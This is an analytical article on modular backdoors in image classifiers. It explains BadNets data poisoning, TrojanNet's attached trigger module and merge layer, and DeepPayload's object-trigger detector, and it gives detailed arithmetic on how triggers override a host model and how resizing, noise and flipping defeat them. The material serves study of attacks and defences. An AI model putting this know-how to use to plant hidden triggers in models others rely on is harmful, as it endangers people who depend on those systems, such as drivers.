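# Modular backdoors in neural networks and the recovery of damaged triggers

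## What a backdoor is and when it counts as modular

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. Nobody can read a network's behaviour from its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, the way a programmer reads source code. So people judge a network mostly by testing it, and ordinary test inputs will almost never contain a secretly chosen trigger.

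Suppose a car uses a classifier to sort camera images of traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and an attacker has planted a backdoor in it whose trigger is a yellow sticker the size of a Post-it note. The classifier labels a bare stop sign correctly, but it labels a stop sign with the sticker "speed limit", which is the output the attacker wants, called the target label. The attacker picks the sticker beforehand, and it works on any stop sign. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a disturbance that somebody computes after training to exploit a weakness in a network nobody has tampered with, usually for one input at a time.

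### Planting a backdoor through the training data

The stop sign comes from one of the papers that opened the field. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted the backdoor by data poisoning, which means putting doctored examples into the training set. They started from 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs. For each image they wanted to poison, they made a copy, pasted a picture of the sticker onto the sign at a size proportional to the sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they added the copies to the training set and trained the network. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a later backdoor paper, writes the pasting step as

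x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

where x is the original image, δ is the picture of the sticker, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the sticker goes and 0 everywhere else.

This procedure doesn't change the network's structure. The network learns to respond to the sticker because training on the doctored labels rewards that response. Attackers can also leave the labels unchanged. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes these clean-label attacks from the dirty-label kind that Gu and colleagues used.

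The poisoned classifier scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a Post-it on a real stop sign, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor survived partial retraining. When they retrained the last layers of a poisoned U.S. network to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

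### How to measure one

The two standard measures of a backdoor are clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If the backdoor lowers it noticeably, the model will fail the user's acceptance test. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns the target label.

Papers compute the attack success rate in slightly different ways. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since a network that reads a stickered speed-limit sign as a speed limit doesn't show that the backdoor worked. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes those images in its definition. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a backdoor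 that did nothing would score nearly 10% by that definition, so small differences between papers don't mean much.

Clean accuracy can also be misleading when it is averaged over all classes. In the sticker experiment, the average fell by less than a point, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. An auditor who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

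A backdoor can also fire on an input that carries no trigger, which is called false activation. This could expose the attacker, and it could make a car misread a stop sign when no one is attacking it. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and they guarded against false activation by checking that this corner is always dark in the clean images. Rare false activations hardly affect clean accuracy. A backdoor that misfires on one in a thousand clean images lowers it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, well within the ordinary variation between two training runs.

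### The switch equation

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write a backdoored model in a simplified general form:

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), with h(x) between 0 and 1

Here x is the input and y is the final output, a list of probabilities over the labels. The host model f is the legitimate classifier, h detects the trigger, and g supplies the attacker's output. The final output y equals the host model's output when h(x) = 0 and the attacker's output when h(x) = 1.

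Values of h between 0 and 1 matter when triggers are damaged. Suppose the host model gives a stop sign 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "speed limit", while g puts everything on "speed limit". If a half-visible sticker raises h only to 0.4, the mixture gives 0.54 for "stop" and 0.46 for "speed limit", and the car stops. At h = 0.5, it gives 0.45 and 0.55, and the car doesn't stop. The outcome changes at about h = 0.44. An attack can therefore fail completely even when the detector partly recognises the trigger. A detector that accepts damaged triggers will, other things equal, also misfire more often on images without a trigger.

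The equation describes what a backdoored model computes, not how anyone built it. Data poisoning makes one network learn f, g and h together, in the same weights. Tang and colleagues point out that these networks learn g and h implicitly, although poisoning papers never mention either. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in the last convolutional layer of one of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons became active if and only if the trigger was in the image. But Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which silencing the backdoor's neurons badly hurt the model's ordinary performance, which suggests that the backdoor and the ordinary function share parts of the network.

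In a modular backdoor, h and g are separate from f. The attacker builds a component, called the attached module, and joins it to a finished host model without retraining it. The part of the module that computes h is called the trigger detector. Tang and colleagues' TrojanNet is the standard early example.

The idea of a modular backdoor already appears in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues open with a diagram of two networks that receive the same image. One classifies it, the other checks for the trigger, and a merging layer picks between their outputs. They set this design aside because in their scenario the user specifies the architecture and would notice an extra network. They used poisoning instead to produce the same behaviour without changing the architecture.

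*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) defines the boundary more precisely. It calls the rule that marks inputs as triggers a verifier, V, and counts a training procedure as poisoning-based if V enters it only through labels. In the stop-sign experiment, the attackers know which images carry a sticker, but the network receives that information only as altered labels and has to learn an approximation of the rule from them. By contrast, an attached module contains the attacker's detector itself.

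A backdoor can be added without poisoning and still not be modular. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists direct changes to a model's weights and extra malicious modules as separate routes. A practical test for modularity is whether someone could delete the addition and recover the host model with its exact original weights. This is possible with an attached module, but poisoning and weight editing leave no separate part to delete.

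If h is exactly 0 on a clean input, the output is the same as the unmodified host model's, so a modular backdoor can lower clean accuracy by no more than its rate of false activation. Poisoning doesn't guarantee this limit, because the same network learns the trigger and classifies speed-limit signs.

### Who could add a module

An attached module changes the model's architecture. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and backdoors, therefore places Tang and colleagues' attack outside the standard threat model (the usual assumptions about what an attacker can do). An attacker who only supplies training data can't add a module. A cloud company that trains a network to the customer's specification could try, but Li and colleagues assume that the customer would notice the changed structure.

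A model supplier has the most freedom because it controls the training data, the training procedure, the weights and the architecture. A buyer who never specified an architecture has nothing to compare the delivered one with. Such a supplier could just as well poison the model. According to Li and colleagues, the supplier does not control the inference pipeline, so the buyer can add a step that resizes, filters or rebuilds every image before it reaches the model.

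A redistributor, someone who passes on a model that others trained, typically has the finished file but not the training data. This makes poisoning awkward and a module attractive. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who can add a few neurons and connections but can neither see the training data nor retrain the model. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at how an attacker might replace a model in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models. The attacker could edit the public wiki page to point to another file, break into the server that hosted the file, or replace the file during an unencrypted download.

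The collection relied for protection on hashes, short fingerprints that change when a file changes. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash listed, and one popular model whose hash did not match its file. None of that model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. They guessed that the model's author had updated it and forgotten to update the hash. A hash also doesn't protect against someone who publishes a backdoored model with its correct hash. These are old observations about one collection, but in 2025 Abbasi and colleagues still listed the supply chain among the persistent gaps in defence.

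Someone with write access to a deployed file, say on the car's computer, is in much the same position as the redistributor, with less room for error. The surrounding software passes in an image of a certain size and reads back a list of probabilities of a certain length, so a module that changed the size or the length would break the application. But this attacker acts after any check the buyer made on delivery.

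A defender's options also depend on access. Guo and colleagues distinguish white-box defences, which can use the model's weights and internal activity, from black-box defences, which use only its inputs and outputs. They also separate defences that work on the data passing through a model from those that work on the model itself. A car maker that has the model file can try both kinds. A customer who can only reach the classifier over a network can filter the images they send but can't examine the model's internals.

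None of the three attackers controls what happens to the sticker between the road and the classifier. Rain, distance and motion blur damage it, and so do resizing and compression inside the system. Any such change to the input is a corruption. Gu and colleagues met a mild form of the problem because their dataset did not record the angle of each sign, so they could not tilt the pasted sticker to match. Abbasi and colleagues report that physical triggers work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. In the switch equation, corruption lowers h(x) towards the point where the host model's answer becomes the output.

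### Autoencoders

One way to undo such damage is to repair the image before the trigger detector sees it, and the usual tool for that is an autoencoder. This is a network in two parts. An encoder E compresses the input x to a short code, and a decoder D rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction loss small, commonly the squared error

L = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

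which adds up the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the code is much shorter than the image, the network can't store every pixel and has to rely on regularities, for instance that stop signs are red and have eight sides.

A denoising autoencoder has a harder task. During training somebody damages each input x to get a corrupted version x̃, gives the network only x̃, and scores the result against the clean original:

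L = ‖x − D(E(x̃))‖²

In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) damaged their inputs by setting a fixed share of randomly chosen values to zero. The network can no longer reconstruct the original perfectly by copying its input, so it must use what it has learned to fill in the missing values from the rest. They wanted to learn useful features for other networks, not to repair pictures, but they note that the method can be used with other kinds of corruption. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) lists Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel a little, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white.

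Vincent and colleagues also describe denoising geometrically. Clean training images lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible images, corruption pushes an image off that surface, and the network learns to push it back. The repairs it makes therefore depend on its training images. A denoising autoencoder trained only on ordinary road signs will tend to remove a yellow sticker as if it were damage, which helps a defender. One that has learned to sharpen blurred images of stickered signs will tend to restore the sticker, which helps the attacker. If it was trained only on stickered signs, it may well add a sticker to a bare sign and cause a false activation.

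### Two meanings of recovering a trigger

The literature uses "recovering" a trigger for two tasks that have little in common. The attacker's task is trigger restoration. The attacker designed the sticker and knows exactly what it looks like, but a particular image shows it blurred or half erased. Restoration rebuilds the trigger in that image well enough for h to respond. A denoising autoencoder suits this task because the attacker can produce any number of damaged and intact pairs to train it on.

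The defender's job is trigger inversion, which means searching for a pattern that would push a suspect model's answers towards one label. The defender may have no triggered images and does not know whether a trigger exists. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a survey of backdoors in language processing, uses the idea of recovering triggers in this sense and gives the example of Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a candidate trigger from the model.

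Attackers and defenders also judge success differently. An attacker restoring a trigger needs it to activate one particular detector, and can check it against the original. A defender doesn't have the original, and the pattern found by inversion may not be the one the attacker chose. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes work by Sun and colleagues, who constructed several different working triggers for backdoored models without knowing the real one. Any of those triggers would be reason enough to reject the model if the defender only wants to know whether to trust it.

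## TrojanNet, a trigger recogniser joined to a finished classifier

The TrojanNet that Tang and colleagues published in 2020 consists of a tiny neural network and a merge layer. The tiny network looks at one small region of the image. If it finds a trigger there, it assigns high confidence to that trigger's target label. Otherwise, it outputs zeros. The merge layer combines this output with the host model's. In the switch equation, the label the tiny network picks serves as g, the attacker's output, and its confidence in that label serves as h.

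Another group also used the name TrojanNet for a different attack, which hides a backdoor in a secret rearrangement of a model's weights. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) covers both attacks, but wrongly says that Tang and colleagues retrain the model together with the module. Tang and colleagues train the module separately and leave the host model's weights unchanged.

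### The trigger and the module

Each trigger is a black-and-white patch, four pixels wide and four pixels high, that looks like a scrap of a QR code. Sixteen pixels with two possible values allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. Tang and colleagues use only the patterns with exactly five zeros and eleven ones, and the number of those is

C(16, 5) = (16 · 15 · 14 · 13 · 12) / (5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1) = 4,368

TrojanNet uses these patterns because ordinary images rarely contain them. Any two differ in at least two pixels, so flipping a single pixel always gives a pattern outside the set. The patch covers 1.6% of the 32×32 images used by the traffic-sign classifier. On the 299×299 images used by the largest classifier, it covers less than 0.02%, and a person could easily miss it.

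The module takes the sixteen pixel values as a list and passes them through four layers of eight neurons each, then through an output layer with one neuron per trigger. Tang and colleagues put its size at 0.01% of the parameters of VGG16, a widely used image classifier. Most of the module's parameters are in the output layer. With one bias per neuron, the four hidden layers have 352 parameters, and each trigger adds nine more. A module for 43 traffic signs would have 739 parameters.

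The output neurons use the sigmoid function, which maps each output separately to a value between 0 and 1, so all the outputs can be close to zero at the same time. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which forces the outputs to add up to 1, and a module built that way would assign some label to every image. Tang and colleagues name sigmoid as the activation function in their text, but their layer-by-layer listing has ReLU in the hidden layers and sigmoid only at the end.

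To join the module to a host model, the attacker chooses which labels to attack, assigns one trigger to each, and removes the output neurons for all other triggers. Labels not under attack get a fixed zero, so that the module has as many outputs as the host. A mask with ones over the chosen 4×4 region and zeros elsewhere selects the pixels that the module receives.

None of these steps depends on what happens inside the host. The attacker needs to know the size of the host's input and the order of its labels, and the same trained module can work with both a traffic-sign classifier and a face recogniser. Tang and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the module, as a watermark that lets a seller recognise copies of a model. It doesn't seem well suited to that, since anyone who finds the module can delete it and keep the model.

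### How the merge layer decides

The simplest way to merge the two lists is a weighted sum, α·y_trojan + (1 − α)·y_origin, where y_trojan is the module's output and y_origin is the host model's. The weight α has to lie between 0.5 and 1. Tang and colleagues add a softmax and a second setting τ, called the temperature:

y = softmax(α·y_trojan/τ + (1 − α)·y_origin/τ)

The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, while keeping their order. The temperature τ controls how far apart the probabilities are. Neither changes which label comes first, so the weighted sum alone determines the predicted label. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.7 in all their experiments and found that τ = 0.1 worked well.

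Suppose the host model, given an image of a stop sign, assigns 0.9 to "stop" and 0.1 to "yield". The image also contains the trigger for "speed limit", which the module recognises with full confidence. The combined scores are 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 for "speed limit" and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "stop", so the attack succeeds.

If damage to the patch lowers the module's confidence from 1.0 to c, the attack still works as long as 0.7 × c is more than 0.27, which requires c to be above about 0.39. At c = 0.40, the product is 0.28 and the car reads a speed limit. At c = 0.35, it is 0.245 and the car stops, as it would at an unaltered sign.

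The cut-off rises with the host's confidence. The module needs 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to override a host that is completely certain, but only about 0.21 when the host gives its best label 0.5. Damaged triggers and accidental activations are therefore both most likely to change the answer on images that the host classifies with low confidence. Tang and colleagues note that a larger α would let a less confident module override the host, but would also cause more false activations.

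Because α is a constant, the merge layer shrinks the host model's probabilities to 30% of their value on every image, with or without a trigger. A defender could use this difference from the switch equation, which returns the host's output exactly when h(x) = 0. Tang and colleagues saw that the smaller probabilities would make the model look less credible, and they introduced the temperature to correct this.

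The correction doesn't work with the printed formula and settings. For the stop sign above without the trigger, in a classifier with 43 labels, the formula lowers the probability of "stop" from the host's original 0.9 to about 0.26. With 1,000 labels, it lowers even a host probability of 1 to about 0.02. A stop sign with the trigger is classified as "speed limit" with a probability of about 0.95.

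The labels keep the same order of probability, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal any of this. But a buyer who looked at the probabilities would see that they are low for almost every answer, even though nearly all the answers are correct. An application that ignored answers with a probability below 50% would stop working. Perhaps the code behind the experiments differs from the printed formula. Either way, clean accuracy is too coarse to support the claim that adding the module leaves the host's behaviour unchanged.

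### Training the module to stay silent

Recognising 4,368 fixed patterns is easy, and Tang and colleagues say that an even smaller network could do it. They made the module larger because it must also output zeros for all other inputs, which they teach it to do through "denoising training".

The training set contains the 4,368 triggers, each with its own correct output, and what Tang and colleagues call noisy inputs, for which the correct output is a list of zeros. The noisy inputs include black-and-white patterns from outside the trigger set and random patches cut from photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection. The first 300 of the 1,000 training passes use only triggers. Tang and colleagues then mix in noisy inputs and raise their share step by step, which they found faster than a constant mixture.

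Despite the similar name, denoising training in TrojanNet has nearly the opposite goal to that of a denoising autoencoder. It teaches the module to reject damaged triggers rather than repair them. A black-and-white trigger with one wrong pixel is a pattern outside the trigger set, and the module should not respond to such patterns.

Blurred or faded triggers are less clear-cut. They contain greys, so they are not among the black-and-white patterns, and they don't look much like patches of ordinary photographs either. The module's response depends on how it generalises from its training examples, and the training procedure gives no particular reason to expect a confident answer.

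Tang and colleagues wanted this strictness to prevent false activation and to weaken the gradients that lead back to the module on clean images. They also use the weak gradients to explain why trigger inversion with Neural Cleanse missed the module.

They first tested the module alone, and it recognised all the triggers with a confidence of 1.0. For the silence test, they cut random patches from the test data of five applications and counted a patch as correct only if every output stayed below 0.0001. The pass rate ranged from 99.85% on ImageNet to 99.98% on traffic signs. An output of 0.001 would fail this test but would almost never change the host's answer, so the true rate of false activation is probably well below the 0.15% that failed on ImageNet, at least for photographs like those in the test.

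### The attack results

The five applications were traffic signs, two collections of faces, the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, and spoken digits. On the four image datasets, Tang and colleagues planted a separate trigger for each of the classifier's labels. For comparison, they poisoned models using BadNets, with one target label per model. "Accuracy lost" in the table is the fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

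| Dataset | Labels attacked with TrojanNet | TrojanNet success rate | TrojanNet accuracy lost | BadNets success rate (one label) | BadNets accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 100% | 0.0 | 97.4% | 0.3 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 100% | 0.0 | 97.2% | 0.6 |
| Pubfig faces | 83 | 100% | 0.1 | 98.4% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 | not run | not run |

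Tang and colleagues write that TrojanNet's loss is 0% on all four datasets, but their results include a figure of 0.1. They left out the ImageNet comparison because retraining such a large classifier would have taken too long. A second poisoning method, which designs a trigger to excite a chosen neuron and then retrains the model on it, reached 99.5% to 100% on the other three datasets and lost 0.16 to 1.4 points of accuracy.

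The 100% results are less impressive than they look, because they follow from how the module and the host classifier are combined. The module recognises every intact trigger with a confidence of 1.0, so the target label gets at least 0.7, while the host can give any other label at most 0.3. An intact trigger in the right place therefore always works, whatever the image shows and however good the classifier is. The experiments confirm that Tang and colleagues joined the parts correctly, but they don't measure how well the attack works when the trigger is photographed, saved in a different file format or exposed to the weather.

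Unlike poisoning, TrojanNet can attack all labels at once. Someone who wants to pass as a particular person to a face recogniser with 1,283 identities can pick the pattern that belongs to that person. Tang and colleagues tried to target several labels with BadNets on traffic signs. It succeeded on 97.4% of triggered images with one target label, 96.5% with two, 67.8% with four and 52.3% with eight, and with eight labels clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. On the Pubfig faces, the success rate fell from 98.4% with one label to 57.1% with eight. TrojanNet stayed at 100% throughout, since each extra label only requires keeping one more output neuron.

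Some of that gap may come from how Tang and colleagues set up the comparison. For every target label they added doctored images equal to 20% of the original training set, so a model with eight target labels trained on more doctored images than clean ones. They themselves suggest that the large number of doctored images caused the decline, and an attacker may need far fewer.

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight backdoor attacks on a common platform. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its BadNets models reached an attack success rate of 93.3% with the default of 1% doctored data. Their clean accuracy was 95.3%, the same as for its version of TrojanNet, against 95.4% for a clean model. These models had a single target label, so the result doesn't settle how well poisoning would work with eight target labels. It does suggest that an attacker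 who wants one label on a small dataset gains little clean accuracy by choosing a module instead of poisoning.

The time saving is harder to dispute. Tang and colleagues estimate that planting one backdoor by retraining takes about a tenth of the original training time, which can be hours or days, while joining a finished module takes a few seconds. The redistributor could not have retrained on the original data anyway, so the comparison hardly matters in that case.

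There is little evidence that the attack works on speech. The classifier in the speech experiment received each spoken digit as a 64×64 picture of its sound frequencies, and Tang and colleagues stamped the trigger onto that picture. They show an example of a spoken "zero" with the trigger but give no attack success rate. To attack through a microphone, somebody would have to produce a sound whose picture contains the exact pattern in the exact place, which is much harder than editing sixteen pixels.

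### Moved, resized and damaged triggers

The module reads only the sixteen pixels under its mask, so a perfect trigger anywhere else in the image has no effect on it.

Tang and colleagues tested this on the Pubfig faces. They put the trigger at points on a grid across the image and drew a heat map of the success rate. Both TrojanNet and BadNets worked only when the trigger was near its original position in the lower right corner. Elsewhere, the success rate of BadNets could fall from 98.4% to 0%.

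The two attacks fail for different reasons. A poisoned network recognises the trigger in only one position because its doctored training images always showed it there, and an attacker can avoid this by varying the position during training. In TrojanNet the wiring fixes the position, so training the module differently would not change it.

Tang and colleagues addressed this by adding a "Trigger Recognizer" in front of the module. This five-layer convolutional network, structured as an autoencoder, searches the image for the patch and passes what it finds to TrojanNet. They report that it greatly enlarged the area in which the attack works, and their heat map supports this, but they give no figures.

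They also don't report how often the combination fires on clean images, though one would expect it to do so more often than the original module. A 224×224 image contains 48,841 positions for a 4×4 patch, and the original module examines only one. A component that searches them all has far more opportunities to find a trigger that isn't there. It also adds more parameters to the host model than the few hundred or few thousand that made TrojanNet inconspicuous.

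Tang and colleagues did not test resizing, but some of its effects can be inferred from the design. Halving an image's width and height typically replaces each block of four pixels with roughly their average. A 4×4 trigger patch then shrinks to 2×2, and its blacks and whites blend into greys. The mask still covers sixteen pixels, so at most four of them can now come from the trigger and the rest are background.

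A sideways shift of one pixel damages the pattern less, but it leaves only three of the patch's four columns under the mask, each one place out of position. The result would not be a trigger on most photographs, but on a plain black or white background it could, by chance, be the trigger for a different label.

Tang and colleagues introduce the attack with a scenario in which somebody pastes a pattern such as a QR code on a real traffic sign. Their traffic-sign classifier takes images of 32×32 pixels, so a car would have to crop the sign from a camera picture and shrink it. The printed pattern would then have to be exactly four pixels wide, aligned with the pixel grid, and in the region under the mask. A slightly different distance or angle would spoil it. The basic design therefore suits an attacker who can edit the image file after the last resizing step, but rarely one who has to rely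 on a camera to capture the trigger.

A defender can exploit the same weakness. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposes flipping, scaling or otherwise transforming each image before the model classifies it, so that a fixed trigger changes place or appearance. A horizontal flip would move a patch from the lower right corner to the lower left and mirror it. That alone should stop the original TrojanNet, which lacks the extra search component, from recognising the trigger.

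Pang and colleagues found that the module tolerates little damage to its input. They built their own version, with the same four layers of eight neurons and the same α and τ, and tested three treatments of the input on CIFAR-10. In the first, they classified 100 copies of each image with slight random noise (a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) and averaged the results. This cut the attack success rate by 89.1 percentage points. Shrinking each image to 95% of its size and enlarging it again cut the rate by 89.9 points on average, with a wide spread between models. Passing the image through an autoencoder cut it by 87.8 points.

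The rate must have started at 100%, because two other defences in the same comparison lowered it by 100 points. The three treatments left it between 10% and 12%. A backdoor that no longer worked would score about the same here, because the count apparently includes images that already belong to the target class. When its trigger was too faint to work, the same attack scored about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on a dataset with 100 classes. The noise and the resizing had therefore disabled the backdoor almost completely.

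The same treatments had little effect on the poisoned BadNets models. Noise lowered their attack success by half a point, resizing by 2.2 points and the autoencoder by 6 points. Pang and colleagues attribute TrojanNet's fragility to its hard-coded trigger and changed architecture, and denoising training probably contributes. Most of that training teaches TrojanNet's module to reject near misses, whereas a network that learns a trigger from poisoned examples gets no such training and learns a looser version of the trigger.

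Faint triggers fail in the same way. When Pang and colleagues blended a trigger into CIFAR-10 images at 80% transparency, BadNets still succeeded on 72.4% of them, while their version of TrojanNet succeeded on 10.3%. Their TrojanNet worked only when the trigger was almost fully opaque.

These figures come from a re-implementation, and Pang and colleagues give the trigger size in their main CIFAR-10 tests as 3×3 pixels, not 4×4. The original module may tolerate somewhat more damage. It is a little surprising that noise of one hundredth of the brightness range can disable a network that only has to tell black pixels from white ones, and a differently trained copy might well still work. The resizing result is easier to believe, because even a mild resize mixes neighbouring pixels, and in a patch this small nearly every pixel has a neighbour of the opposite colour.

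## DeepPayload, a detector and a switch for camera images

TrojanNet rarely suits an attacker who has to rely on a camera. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) presents a module designed for this harder case. The trigger is a real object, and the attacker doesn't know what its size, position, lighting or viewing angle will be in the picture.

DeepPayload targets models inside phone apps. Like TrojanNet's attacker, DeepPayload's has only the finished model. The attacker can't retrain it because the developers have frozen the weights to make it run faster. One example is a smart camera that reports trespassers. With the module attached, the camera seems to work as before but doesn't report a trespasser who is holding the trigger object.

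The module has two parts. A small trigger detector receives the same image as the host model and estimates the probability p that the image contains the trigger. A conditional module then outputs either the host's answer or a fixed answer that the attacker chose in advance. As with TrojanNet, the attacker can train the detector before choosing a host.

### A switch made of arithmetic

An ordinary program would make this choice with an "if" statement. A neural network has no such statement and applies the same numerical operations to every input. Li and colleagues therefore built the choice out of arithmetic, using two masks, one of which is always 1 while the other is 0:

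m = sign(ReLU(p − 0.5))

y = m·g + (1 − m)·f(x)

As in the switch equation, f(x) is the host's output and g is the attacker's. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and sign turns any positive number into 1. The first mask, m, is therefore 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the second mask is 1 − m. Li and colleagues give 0.5 as the threshold but don't subtract it from p in their printed operations. Without that subtraction, the threshold would be zero and the module would activate on nearly every image.

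Suppose the host gives a stop sign a score of 0.9 for "stop", and the attacker has set g to 0.99 for "speed limit". If a half-hidden sticker raises p to 0.49, the output is the host's 0.9 for "stop", but if it raises p to 0.51, the output is the attacker's 0.99 for "speed limit". The host's confidence doesn't affect which output is used, whereas in TrojanNet's weighted sum a high score from the host can outweigh a low one from the module.

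The hard switch also leaves the host's probabilities unchanged whenever the detector stays below the threshold, so a buyer who examines them on clean images finds nothing odd. But g is a constant, so every triggered image produces exactly the same probabilities. An ordinary classifier would almost never do that for different photographs, so someone who logged the outputs could notice it.

### Training on simulated photographs

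A detector would normally need photographs of an object at many distances, angles and light levels to recognise it reliably. Li and colleagues simulated this variety instead. They assumed that the attacker has five photos of the trigger, and took 13,394 unrelated pictures from ImageNet. They randomly changed the trigger's size, slant and brightness, then blended it into a copy of each picture. Finally, they rotated the pictures to imitate a tilted camera.

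The detector also needed examples without the trigger. Half were the original pictures, and the other half contained a "false trigger", a random image blended in by the same method. Without the false triggers, the detector could have learned to recognise any pasted object instead of the one the attacker chose. Training took about an hour.

The network's design also helps it detect a trigger anywhere in the image. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Li and colleagues follow several of these layers with global max pooling, which keeps only the strongest match for each filter and discards its position. A trigger in the top left corner then gives much the same result as one in the bottom right. TrojanNet needed an extra search component to handle triggers in different positions.

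The detector pools at several depths so that it can recognize a trigger whether it appears small or large in the image. It first resizes every image to 160×160 pixels. Each value in the first pooled layer depends on a 7×7-pixel region, and each value in the last depends on a 91×91-pixel region, more than half the width of the image. A distant trigger can therefore register in the early layers and a close one in the later layers.

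The module never rebuilds the trigger. Its detector is trained on dim and slanted icons so that it can recognise them as they appear, which makes a restoration step unnecessary for the kinds of variation that the attacker simulated. Li and colleagues did not simulate blur, noise or compression, so their results don't show how well the detector would work on images damaged in those ways. Shrinking the image can also destroy a small trigger. A sticker 100 pixels wide in a picture 1,600 pixels wide would be only ten pixels wide in the detector's input.

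### Photographs from thirty users

To test the detector, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to each take four photos indoors, four outdoors and four portraits. In each group of four, one photo had no trigger and the other three each showed a different one: an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask. The participants made or found these objects themselves.

Recall is the share of photos with the trigger in which the detector finds it. Precision is the share of the detector's activations that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including those on photos without a trigger.

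| Trigger | Recall on simulated images | Recall on users' photos | Precision on users' photos | Accuracy on users' photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon | 98.6% | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten T | 94.1% | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 94.3% | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The backdoor in *DeepPayload* has an attack success rate of 89.3% for the alert icon, measured by the detector's recall, and a much lower rate for the other two objects. The abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but that is the detector's accuracy for the alert icon, which also counts clean photos that the detector correctly ignored.

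All three detectors did worse on real photographs than on simulated ones, and the one for the T dropped 36 points. People write a T in different ways, and five examples can't cover the range. An attacker who used the same printed letter in training and in the attack would probably do better than 58%. Li and colleagues also trained a detector from MobileNetV2, a standard image classifier with over 70 times as many parameters. It found the icon in 99.7% of the simulated images but only 69.0% of the photographs. The researchers suspect the larger network overfitted to the simulated images.

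The percentages for the icon match 75 detections in 84 photos that showed it and two false activations in 86 photos that didn't. The face mask's false activation rate of nearly 12% matches ten in 86. A host with the face mask module would misclassify so many ordinary pictures that its users would probably complain.

Even the icon's precision of 97.4% is inflated, because about half the test photos contained the trigger. If only one image in a thousand contained it, the detector would, at the same rates, fire on about 23 clean images for every image with the icon, and fewer than one activation in twenty would be correct.

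Li and colleagues then attached the icon's module to five ImageNet classifiers and ran 2,000 test images through each. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The module added 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds to processing times of 29 to 192 milliseconds, though they ran the experiments on a server, not a phone.

The fall in accuracy understates how often the module misfires, because a misfire on an image the host already misclassifies doesn't lower accuracy. These hosts classified 64% to 76% of the images correctly, so the module must have misfired on roughly 1.3% to 2% of the images. That rate agrees with the two misfires in 86 photographs and is about ten times the upper limit estimated for TrojanNet from the silence test.

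DeepPayload thus activates falsely more often, but its trigger can be almost any object and can appear anywhere in the picture. It is also larger, with 30,625 parameters for one trigger and one target output, about 40 times as many as a TrojanNet module for 43 traffic signs.

### A less successful retest

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, rebuilt DeepPayload to compare it with their own attack, which retrains the host. Their detector for the handwritten T was 83.5% accurate. On two small classifiers designed for phones, DeepPayload succeeded on 68.4% of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by 5.7 and 7.8 points. On the larger ResNet50 and VGG16, it succeeded on 87.5% but reduced clean accuracy by 36.7 and 35.0 points. Li and colleagues had reported a loss of 0.9 points for each of these two larger models.

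The module runs beside the host and changes only the final output, which is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' suggestion that it disrupts how the larger networks extract features. For the module to cause such a loss, its detector must have fired on more than half of the clean images that the host would have classified correctly.

The detector may have received pixel values on the wrong scale. The common Keras versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 expect a different scale from the two phone models, and a detector trained on one scale could easily misfire on the other. If that was the cause, the attacker needs to know how an app prepares its images, and Li and colleagues go too far in saying that the attack requires no prior knowledge of the host.

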